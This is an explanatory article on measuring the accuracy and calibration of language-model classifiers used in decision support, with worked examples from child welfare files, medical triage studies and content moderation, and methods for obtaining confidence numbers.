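# Accuracy and calibration of language-model classifications in decision support

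## What classification, ground truth and confidence mean

Classification is the sorting of cases into categories fixed in advance, such as urgent or not urgent, or fraudulent or honest. A large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next, can do this from written instructions alone. That makes it attractive wherever cases arrive as prose, as in hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices. A person or another program then acts on the result. How far they should rely on it depends on how often the model's classifications match the facts, and on how well the confidence attached to them indicates whether they are correct.

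### From a case file to a decision

Suppose a caseworker's summary in a child welfare investigation says that the father tested positive for methamphetamine, that a visiting worker smelled alcohol on his breath, and that he takes Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. An official has to decide whether to require treatment for opioid use. There are hundreds of such files, so the official asks a language model to label opioids as present or absent in each one.

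The father is invented, but Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested a real classifier on this question in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, using real files from one Midwestern US state. The classifier was gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model small enough to run on an agency's own computers. Their prompt lists what counts as a mention of each of seven classes of substance. For opioids, the list includes heroin, fentanyl, track marks, methadone clinics and Suboxone. The prompt then asks for "Present" or "Absent" for each class, with the exact phrases that support the answer, in a fixed format that software can read. Given the father's file, a model that follows these instructions would return "Present" for opioids and quote "Suboxone".

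That label is correct but could still mislead the official. Under the prompt's rules, treatment, recovery and even mere concerns about a substance all count as "Present", so a man two years sober gets the same label as a man who injects heroin. Counting mentions was reasonable for Perron and colleagues, who wanted statistics from old files, but the official wants to know whether the father uses opioids now. Improving the model would not solve this problem, because the question in the prompt is different from the one the decision depends on.

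Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When gpt-oss:20b receives the definitions and the father's file, it assigns probabilities to "Present" and "Absent", and the program picks one. Older text classifiers had to learn each category from labelled examples, but gpt-oss:20b was not trained on labelled child welfare files for this job. It uses a page of definitions instead, so changing the page produces a new classifier within minutes.

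Anything else in the prompt can also change the label. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested systems that show the model earlier cases and their outcomes. Flipping those outcomes moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's decisions 24.9 percentage points toward the flipped answers, although the largest Claude and GPT models showed no detectable shift of this kind. A prompt may also use ordinary words in a professional sense without explaining them. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a locally run model marked too many child welfare notes as relevant to a family's service plan, partly because the plans used vague-looking terms with specific meanings in the field.

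The choice of model matters at least as much. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) gave 46 models the same prompt, asking whether each of 29 conditions appeared in 380 hospital notes. A very small model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, answered yes almost every time, so it found all the conditions, but only 15% of its yes answers were correct. Llama 3.3 70B, among the best, found 76% of the conditions, and 70% of its yes answers were correct. These models are now some generations old. Many replies did not end in a clear yes or no, so the researchers used another model to extract the labels. About 4% of replies yielded no label.

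Decision support means that the classification informs a person who makes the decision and could decide otherwise. In the US, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device only if the software is "not intended to replace or direct" the clinician's judgment and the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft from the UK data protection regulator, defines a decision as solely automated when it involves no meaningful human involvement. In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws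 strongly on it.

We therefore can't tell much from the product's name about whether the classifier supports a decision or makes one. It supports a decision if the official reads the quoted word "Suboxone" and asks what the father takes it for, but it has in effect made the decision if the official signs whatever it marks "Present".

### What a label can be compared with

Ground truth is the fact that a classification should match, whether or not anyone has recorded it correctly. A reference label is the recorded answer used in place of the ground truth to test a classifier. Developers often call reference labels "ground truth", as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* does, which makes it easy to forget that the labels can be wrong. Reference labels come from four sources, and the value of agreeing with a label depends on its source.

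The best ground truth is a fact that somebody established without reading the text the model read. A laboratory can test the father's urine. An employment record can show whether an applicant ever served as a police officer. Such records would have helped the US immigration agency ICE, where an AI tool put every recruit with the word "officer" in their résumé into the short training course for experienced police, according to The Independent. Agreement with such a fact shows that the label was correct on that point, but not that labels would be correct for people nobody tested, and agencies tend to test the people they already suspect. Mukherjee and colleagues decided against using hospital billing codes as a guide to diagnoses because the codes contain mistakes and omissions. *Fast, Accurate Assignment of Clinical Diagnoses From Patient Notes* (Martin, Payan and colleagues, 2025) used a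 better record, a registry that people maintain by hand, to check whether GPT-4o could tell from early notes which children in intensive care had bacterial pneumonia. A registry that draws on the same hospital's charts is still only partly independent of the notes.

Some classifications concern the future and are checked against a later outcome, such as a loan default, a relapse, or a death within a year of a lung transplant. Agreement with the outcome shows that the classifier can predict it, which is often what the decision requires. But acting on a prediction can change the outcome or prevent anyone from observing it. If an official orders treatment because the model flagged a father as likely to relapse, and he then stays sober, the prediction is recorded as a false alarm even though it may have been a good warning. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.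 A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a predicted probability was right, since a patient with a 10% risk of dying sometimes dies.

For many questions no such fact exists, and the reference is the judgment of experts, which is not always a consensus. In the child welfare study, a single reviewer read the same narratives as the model, apparently with the model's answer in view. Agreement therefore shows that the label fits the text as a trained reader understands it, but not whether the caseworker's text describes the family accurately. When several experts take part, their agreement may partly reflect a convention. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work without seeing any automated verdict. They then had to meet to decide whether an agent that broke a rule and later corrected itself had complied, and decided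 that it had. The opposite decision would also have been defensible, and would have changed the reference labels even though the facts were the same.

Expert reference labels are weakest on hard cases. If 55% of qualified experts would say yes to a certain kind of file, the majority label is yes, and another qualified expert would match it 55% of the time. A coin flip would match it 50% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where experts are unsure, a test may not distinguish an expert from a random labeller. A model that scores 55% on such files might be as good as an expert or might be guessing. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) also warned that it is dangerous to treat reference labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain. The managers in their study better understood the risks and benefits of each AI tool once they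 discovered the gap between the tool's "know-what" and the experts' "know-how".

Another model's verdict is the easiest reference to get and the one to trust least. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* notes that disagreement among automated evaluators cannot show which of them is right. Agreement is not much better evidence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one collection of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, at least about double the rate expected by chance, and more accurate models were more alike. Shared errors also weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the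 right answer on 98.4% of questions.

In a yes/no task, two models that are both wrong about a file always give the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right if they tend to err on the same files. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of files. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of files, and about 99% of those shared labels are right. If they err on exactly the same files, they agree on every file, but only 90% of the labels are right.

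Researchers rely on agreement between models anyway, often because they have nothing else. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) had three models classify news of political pressure on the US central bank and kept the events on which at least two agreed, arguing that the models' errors were "plausibly independent". The findings on correlated errors make that doubtful, though Baretti and colleagues also validated the labels against human readers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), engineers scored 15 of the 54 items in one test set, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its results for most of the set measure agreement with a model.

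### Accuracy, confidence, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the classifier's label matches the reference label. A missed case and a false alarm lower it equally.

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 given as the probability that a particular classification is right, such as 0.8 for "opioids present" in the father's file. Calibration is how closely these numbers match how often the classifications are right. If the model gives 0.8 to its classifications of ten files and eight are right, it is calibrated on those files. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right classifications above wrong ones, regardless of the exact numbers. If every right classification has a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, discrimination is perfect, but the numbers are nearly useless as probabilities.

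The three properties come apart easily. Here are four imaginary classifiers that each label the same 100 files, and each get 90 right:

| Classifier | Confidence it gives | Labels that are right | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 on every file | 90 of 100 | Poor: too high | None |
| B | 0.90 on every file | 90 of 100 | Perfect | None |
| C | 1.00 on 80 files, 0.50 on 20 | 80 of 80, 10 of 20 | Perfect | Good |
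| D | 0.60 on 80 files, 0.55 on 20 | 80 of 80, 10 of 20 | Poor: too low on the 80 | Same as C |

An official using C can catch all ten errors by rechecking 20 files. B's average confidence matches its accuracy, but its scores don't show which files to recheck. D ranks the files as usefully as C, but an office that rechecks everything below 0.8 would recheck all 100 files. A is the dangerous one because its ten errors look exactly like its correct classifications.

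*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates calibration without usefulness with a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Such a model can also be highly accurate without being useful. If 2% of files involve inhalants, a program that answers "Absent" with confidence 0.98 for every file, without reading any of them, is 98% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but it will never find an inhalant case.

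In real models, too, calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. *General Decision Models* (2026) measured accuracy and the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, on sets of 200 questions. On questions about global public opinion, DeepSeek V4-Flash was right 50.5% of the time both with and without extended reasoning, but the gap was 0.072 with it and 0.138 without it. Two hundred questions is a small sample for estimating this gap, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

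### Doubt about a case and doubt about the classifier

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, separate direct uncertainty, which concerns a fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. Classification has a version of both. A confidence of 0.8 on the father's file indicates uncertainty about one case, which a phone call to his clinic might remove. There is also uncertainty about the classifier, because labels marked 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time in this office. Checking that requires a sample of the office's own files with trustworthy reference labels.

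The child welfare study shows how much of this uncertainty remains after a careful test. For each substance, the reviewer checked 100 files that the model had marked "Present". For alcohol, all 100 labels were right, with a 95% interval extending down to 96.3%. For inhalants, 35 were right, with an interval from 26% to 45%. In one file, the model had taken tubes for snorting cocaine and heroin as a sign of inhalants. The intervals account only for chance in which 100 files were drawn, and not for differences in another state's paperwork or a reviewer's mistakes.

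They also don't show how reliable an "Absent" label is, because Perron and colleagues did not measure how often the model missed each substance. The misses can be roughly estimated from another part of the study, in which the same model labelled the same files twice. For stimulants, 484 of 7,707 files changed label between the two runs, so one of the two labels must be wrong in each of those files. The reviewer found 99% of "Present" labels for stimulants correct. At that rate, the two runs contain about 38 wrong "Present" labels in total, so nearly all of the 484 errors must be misses. By this estimate, the model missed roughly one stimulant file in ten per run, not counting any it missed both times. The estimate assumes that the 99% holds for these files too.

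Developers rarely publish figures on how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Even a published figure would measure calibration on the developer's test questions, not on this office's files. So the official can usually learn more about the father with a phone call, but has no comparably quick way to learn how often the classifier is wrong.

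## Measuring accuracy when errors are unequal and the reference can be wrong

Accuracy counts every error the same, which is a problem when one answer is much rarer than the other. Suppose an office has 10,000 files, and in 200 of them the parent really is misusing opioids. A classifier flags 180 of those 200 files and 490 of the other 9,800.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
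| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all files that are truly positive, which in this table is 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive files that the classifier flags, 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly negative files that it does not flag, 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are truly positive, 180 of 670, or about 27%.

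So nearly three in four flags are false, even though the classifier is right on 94.9% of all files. A program that answered "no" for every file would be right more often, on 98% of them.

Precision is the quantity an official notices, because the official sees the flagged files. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends directly on how common the positives are:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

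In a clinic where 20% of files are positive, the same classifier would have a precision of 82%. Prevalence can vary this much within one organisation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7% of randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky were labelled unsafe by hand, compared with 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky's own moderation system had already picked out. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a precision of about 33% on the random posts and 99% on the preselected ones, so a vendor who tested only on preselected posts could truthfully advertise 99% precision.

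At very low prevalence, specificity matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pinterest, the image-sharing site. If 0.1% of what users view breaks a rule and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

Real classifiers can be much worse than the one in the table. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Haiku, a small Claude model, label 1.25 million comments under news articles. Haiku flagged 65.1% of the comments labeled toxic in the reference, 18.8% of the rest, and 22.3% overall. These figures imply that about 7.6% of the comments were toxic according to the reference, so only about 22% of Haiku's flags matched it. Haiku's accuracy was about 80%, while labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 92% accurate.

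Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of plain agreement, because plain agreement is easy to get when one answer dominates. Kappa takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected if two labellers each flagged at random at their own usual rate, and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The program that always says no scores 0, the classifier in the table scores about 0.40, and Haiku scored 0.25.

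### When the reference is wrong

The table has columns for "truly positive" and "truly negative", but nobody running a real test knows which column a file belongs in. They have only reference labels, which also contain errors.

Take a yes/no task, with a model of accuracy *a* and a reference of accuracy *r*. If the two err independently, both are right on a share *ar* of the cases. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), and there they agree as well. So:

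agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If a model and its reference are each 95% accurate, they agree on 90.5% of cases. A tester who treats the reference as the truth will report that the model is wrong on 9.5% of cases, nearly twice its real error rate. Even a perfect model would score only 95% against this reference. A tester who knows the reference's accuracy, *r*, can calculate the model's real accuracy as (agreement − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1).

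When positives are rare, errors in the reference lower measured sensitivity more than measured accuracy. Suppose a perfect model labels the 10,000 files, of which 200 are positive, and the reference is wrong at random on 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives. The reference then labels 296 files positive, of which 198 are real positives and 98 are negatives. The model flags only the 198, so its measured sensitivity is 67%. The tester would conclude that the model misses a third of all cases, but all 98 apparent misses are errors in the reference.

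In both examples the faulty reference makes the model look worse than it is. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If *s* is the share of all cases on which model and reference are both wrong, then:

agreement = *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*s*

When the model and the reference are each 95% accurate, their agreement can range from 90%, if they never err on the same file, to 100%, if they always do. The formula implies that the model looks more accurate than it is whenever it repeats more than half of the reference's mistakes. That can easily happen if the reviewer sees the model's answer before deciding, or if another language model supplied the reference labels. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether it overstates or understates the model's accuracy.

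Using models to choose which cases experts review saves expert time, but it can leave the models' shared errors in the reference. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of content moderation, had GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 judge each case twice and sent any case on which the four judgments disagreed to human experts. A mistake that both models make both times causes no disagreement, so it can go unreviewed. *RuleSafe-VL* also removed cases that remained ambiguous after expert review. This makes the reference cleaner, but an office can't remove its ambiguous files, so a classifier will probably do worse there than on the test.

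### How far people and models disagree

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna's judgments as the reference for whether claims in machine-written biographies were correct. Two team members with web access then checked a sample. On 109 claims from English biographies, the two team members agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, and the model agreed with them 75.7% of the time.

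If the two people were equally accurate and erred independently, their 88.1% agreement would mean, by the agreement formula, that each was right about 94% of the time. The model would then be right about 79% of the time, so errors in the human labels would explain only a small part of its shortfall. These estimates are rough because the model could also answer "uncertain", and people who consult the same websites probably share some errors.

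The two people agreed on all 71 Hindi claims, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that the reference is correct. Neither speaks Hindi, so both worked from an English translation by another OpenAI model, and any mistranslation would have misled them both.

Sometimes the reference does not settle whether a claim is true. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used another model to check claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. The articles score 68% if unsettled claims count as failures and about 98% if they are excluded. Neither number is the share of claims that are true, and a report that gives only one is hard to interpret.

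Dobi and colleagues had a stronger reference. They compared human reviewers and models with labels that experts on Pinterest's policies had settled. Their baseline was a single trained reviewer who was not an expert. Pinterest keeps the actual levels confidential, so the paper gives only differences from that reviewer. These are the differences for one policy area, in percentage points:

| Labeller | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
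|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | −8.0 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, given the complete policy | +2.0 | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | −3.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | +2.7 | +3.7 |

Three reviewers voting did better than one on every measure. A single reviewer is therefore a noticeably worse reference than a panel, and a model tested against a single reviewer's answers would be marked wrong on some cases it got right.

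The models differ mostly in which error they make. Claude Opus 4.6 missed many violations but raised few false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse. This pattern varied with the policy area and the setup. In a second policy area, where Pinterest's engineers had not yet tuned the prompt with the experts, Claude raised more false alarms than the human reviewer. Within the first area, GPT-5.4 leaned toward missed violations in one setup and toward false alarms in the other, which included the complete policy document and had sensitivity 10 points higher and specificity 5 points lower.

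Dobi and colleagues favour the panel of three models, although Gemini alone does better if the changes in sensitivity and specificity are simply added (+0.7 against −2.3). The case for the panel depends on prevalence. In the office with 10,000 files, a one-point change in specificity affects 98 files, while a one-point change in sensitivity affects 2. If these differences carried over to that office, the panel would raise about 590 fewer false flags than Gemini and miss 18 more real cases. Which is better depends on how serious a missed case is compared with a false flag.

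### The ChatGPT Health triage study

In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of whether ChatGPT Health, the health version of OpenAI's chatbot, tells people to go to the emergency room when it should. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health the month before. The study involves unequal errors, a disputed reference and a small number of cases.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which a team wrote 60 vignettes, short descriptions of a patient's situation, across 21 medical specialties. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The four possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The team presented each vignette in 16 versions, which produced 960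 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers such as a lack of insurance.

The chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its overall accuracy on the 60 vignettes in their basic version was 80%, which does not reveal either problem.

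The 52%, however, comes from only four vignettes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used the published data to trace it to 33 of 64 answers. All 64 were answers to the only four vignettes for which the emergency department was the one acceptable answer. Two of these described an asthma attack and two described ketoacidosis, and one of each pair included test results.

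Before publication, a referee had questioned whether four emergency vignettes were enough to support the study's main claim, in first comments included in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by describing the study as a stress test and adding four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot handled these well. If all 128 answers on the new cases were right, pooling them with the original 64 would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage is the chatbot's failure rate for emergencies in general, because the cases were not a sample of the emergencies people bring to it. The study is still useful because it shows that ChatGPT Health could fail badly on some dangerous cases.

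After reading the revised paper, the referee was still concerned that the original emergencies covered only two conditions and that asthma accounted for most of the failures. The referee also wrote that, since the 16 versions hardly changed the answers, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

Another referee doubted that vignettes written by clinicians resemble what consumers type. The researchers replied that their vignettes were the best case, with complete and well-organised information, so real performance was unlikely to be better. OpenAI took nearly the opposite view. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that a single verdict on a single prompt did not reflect typical use. OpenAI had also written that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew,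 2026). The disclaimer is a weak objection, because people will ask the chatbot whether they need a doctor anyway. The point about conversation is a better one, and other researchers have tested it.

Lin describes a British trial with 1,298 adults. When researchers gave three chatbots the full medical scenarios, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right course of action 56% of the time. Ordinary people who discussed the same scenarios with the chatbots identified the condition 34% of the time and chose the right course of action 44% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or another usual source. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the drop partly to the people, who left things out or misread the replies, and partly to the models, which could give too much weight to a single term.

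Newer models have trouble with conversations too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a five-level urgency scale. It scored them with a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. Given complete hospital records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse when given a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and information after the first four turns hardly improved their scores. On 50 conversations in which each model or clinician could choose when to decide, the best model scored 0.295 and three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94.

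The models also agreed with one another more than with the correct answers, so using one model's answers as the reference would have overstated another's accuracy. One limitation is that a language model wrote these 50 conversations, although the clinicians read them without difficulty. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning for the main test, but switching it on did not help the four larger models.

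Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the original study's 60 basic vignettes on six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original prompt, 81.8% of the answers were acceptable, about the same as ChatGPT Health's result. In the four emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 8 of 48 answers, all on the asthma vignette without test results. ChatGPT Health had also failed on only one of the four.

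### How much the prompt changes the score

The original prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. To measure the effect of this, Fraile Navarro and colleagues first wrote an asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 0 out of 25 times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times with letters and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

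This result did not hold up on the study's own vignettes, so it does not prove that the letters caused the errors. On those vignettes, patient-style messages scored 78.7% with free answers and 84.4% with a forced letter, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. For the four emergencies, answers were too low 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time with free answers.

The 50% figure depends heavily on how the answers were scored. In every one of those failures, the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers, which were also language models, chose "within 24 to 48 hours" over the other nearest option, "emergency department now". A human scorer might reasonably call some of those answers safe.

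A physician also re-examined 15 answers on which the physician's earlier label had disagreed with the reference or with both scorers. The physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the range that the original study accepted in only 6 of the 15. Because these were the contested answers, the rate of agreement for the whole set is surely higher, but some of what the study counted as error was disagreement between doctors.

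An office that tests a classifier should use the exact prompt and answer format it will use in practice, and also test a few rewordings of the prompt. If rewordings with the same meaning change the score by several points, a single score is not precise to within a few points.

### How many cases a test really contains

The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases is:

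*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 33 failures in 64 answers this gives 52%, plus or minus 12 points. But the formula assumes 64 independent cases, and the 16 versions of each vignette are nearly identical. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each case and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to versions of the same case. If the versions never change the answer, *ρ* is 1 and the 64 answers count as only 4. With 2 failures in 4 cases, an exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%. ChatGPT Health's answers did vary a little between versions, so the actual uncertainty lies between these extremes, but the plain formula makes the 52% look far more precise than it is.

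Rare positives cause a similar shortage, because only truly positive cases count toward sensitivity. Suppose the official with 10,000 files draws 500 at random and has an expert label them. About 10 will be positive. If the classifier flagged 9 of the 10, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. (The simple formula fails here, giving an upper limit of 109%.) To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the official would need about 140 positive files, which would mean drawing about 7,000 files at random.

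Checking only flagged files, as in the child welfare study, takes much less work, but it measures precision and doesn't count misses. To look for misses with fewer labels, Dobi and colleagues use a separate risk score to sample suspicious content more often, then weight each item to correct for the oversampling. For the same number of labels, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations. An office could similarly oversample files with any mention of drugs, as long as it also samples some without one.

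Researchers often use the bootstrap to get confidence intervals for scores such as kappa, which have no simple interval formula. Srirag and colleagues redrew their test cases at random 10,000 times, recalculated the score each time, and used the spread of the results as the interval. When cases come in groups, like the 16 versions of a vignette, the tester should redraw whole groups.

### Cases the model has seen before

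A larger test does not help if its cases were in the model's training data, because the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. Ramaswamy and colleagues committed to publishing all their vignettes and data, which allowed others to check the 52%, but any model trained since then may have been trained on them. Reference labels can also end up in training data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* notes that several of the classifiers it compares were trained on labels from the same collection of comments it uses for testing.

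Memorising the reference labels is the extreme case of shared errors. A model that had memorised every label from a 95% accurate reference would repeat all of the reference's mistakes, so it would score 100% on those cases but be right on only 95% of them. It might do much worse on new cases. An office can easily avoid this problem by testing the model on its own recent files, which have never been public. Developers of public tests have to write new questions and keep most of them secret.

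In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this for a test of questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They published only about a fifth of the 544 questions. They mainly wanted to know whether models get such questions right every time, so the questions come in families of four close variants, and each model had to answer repeatedly.

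The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family of question variants as solved only if the model was consistently right across variants and repeated runs, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five solved every family when one success was enough, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

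These percentages don't apply directly to an office's files. The starting questions were all ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading a picture. A classifier that reads plain text may well be more consistent. Still, for any classifier, an accuracy of 97% could mean that the model always fails on the same 3% of files, or that it has a 3% chance of failing on any file in each run. In the second case, it would get four runs in a row right on only about 89% of files, and a parent's label could depend on when the office ran the program.

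Running the classifier twice on the same files distinguishes these cases without reference labels. If the two runs disagree on a share *d* of the files, their average error rate on a yes/no question is at least *d*/2, which is 3.1% for the stimulant labels in the child welfare study. The actual rate may be higher because runs that agree can both be wrong, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was on all 25 of its attempts at the asthma case.

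## How a confidence number is obtained from a language model

Running a classifier twice reveals files it labels inconsistently, but an official who can recheck only some files needs a confidence number for each one. The office can get this number by reading the probability the model gave its label, asking the model to state its confidence, running the model several times and counting matching answers, or showing the model an answer and asking whether it is true. These methods can give very different numbers for the same file.

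### The probability of the label token

The words or pieces of words that a language model predicts are called tokens. Suppose that a model about to label the father's file gives "Present" a probability of 0.72 and "Absent" 0.08. The other 0.20 is spread over tokens that are not valid labels, such as "The". The program ignores those and rescales the rest:

confidence in "Present" = P("Present") / (P("Present") + P("Absent")) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90

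With more labels, the denominator is the sum over all of them. The method costs nothing extra, because the model computes these probabilities anyway.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) provides much of the early evidence that such numbers can be trusted. The researchers gave Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models' probabilities matched the share of right answers well, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved the match. The format mattered a lot. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A classifier with an "unclear" or "other" label may well have the same problem.

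Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, so their customers can't use this method. Where they are available, later training and written reasoning can push the probabilities so close to 1 that they no longer distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

### A confidence the model states

An office that receives only text from a model can ask it to state its confidence as a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told models to give "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". They compared the stated probability with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, which they used as a substitute for token probabilities because most of the services did not provide them. Their main measure was the calibration gap, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by similar confidence.

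On science exam questions, GPT-4's gap was 0.219 for the sampled probabilities and 0.201 for the stated ones. The gap fell to 0.056 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, so most of the improvement came from making the model list alternatives. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the same change in prompt reduced the gap from 0.350 to 0.198, which is still large.

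Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models' stated confidences mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were well above the models' accuracy. They also measured how well the confidences ranked right answers above wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. GPT-4 averaged 0.627 over eight sets of questions.

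On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 solved 93.6% after reasoning step by step. It gave 100% confidence to every answer, much like the imaginary classifier A, which gave every file 0.99. Its calibration gap was only 0.064.

These are old models, and calibration improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But in newer classification tests, models still tend to give one of a few round numbers as their confidence.

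### Agreement among repeated samples

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs on one file can end in different labels. If *M* further runs produce labels *y*₁ to *y*_M, the confidence in the original label *y* is the share that match it:

confidence = (number of runs with *y*ᵢ = *y*) / *M*

Xiong and colleagues found that using five samples from GPT-3.5 instead of a single stated confidence raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on the school mathematics problems, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on questions of professional law. A likely reason is that faulty arithmetic leads to many different wrong numbers, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so wrong runs are more likely to agree. A yes/no label has only one wrong answer, so an office should expect results closer to those for law.

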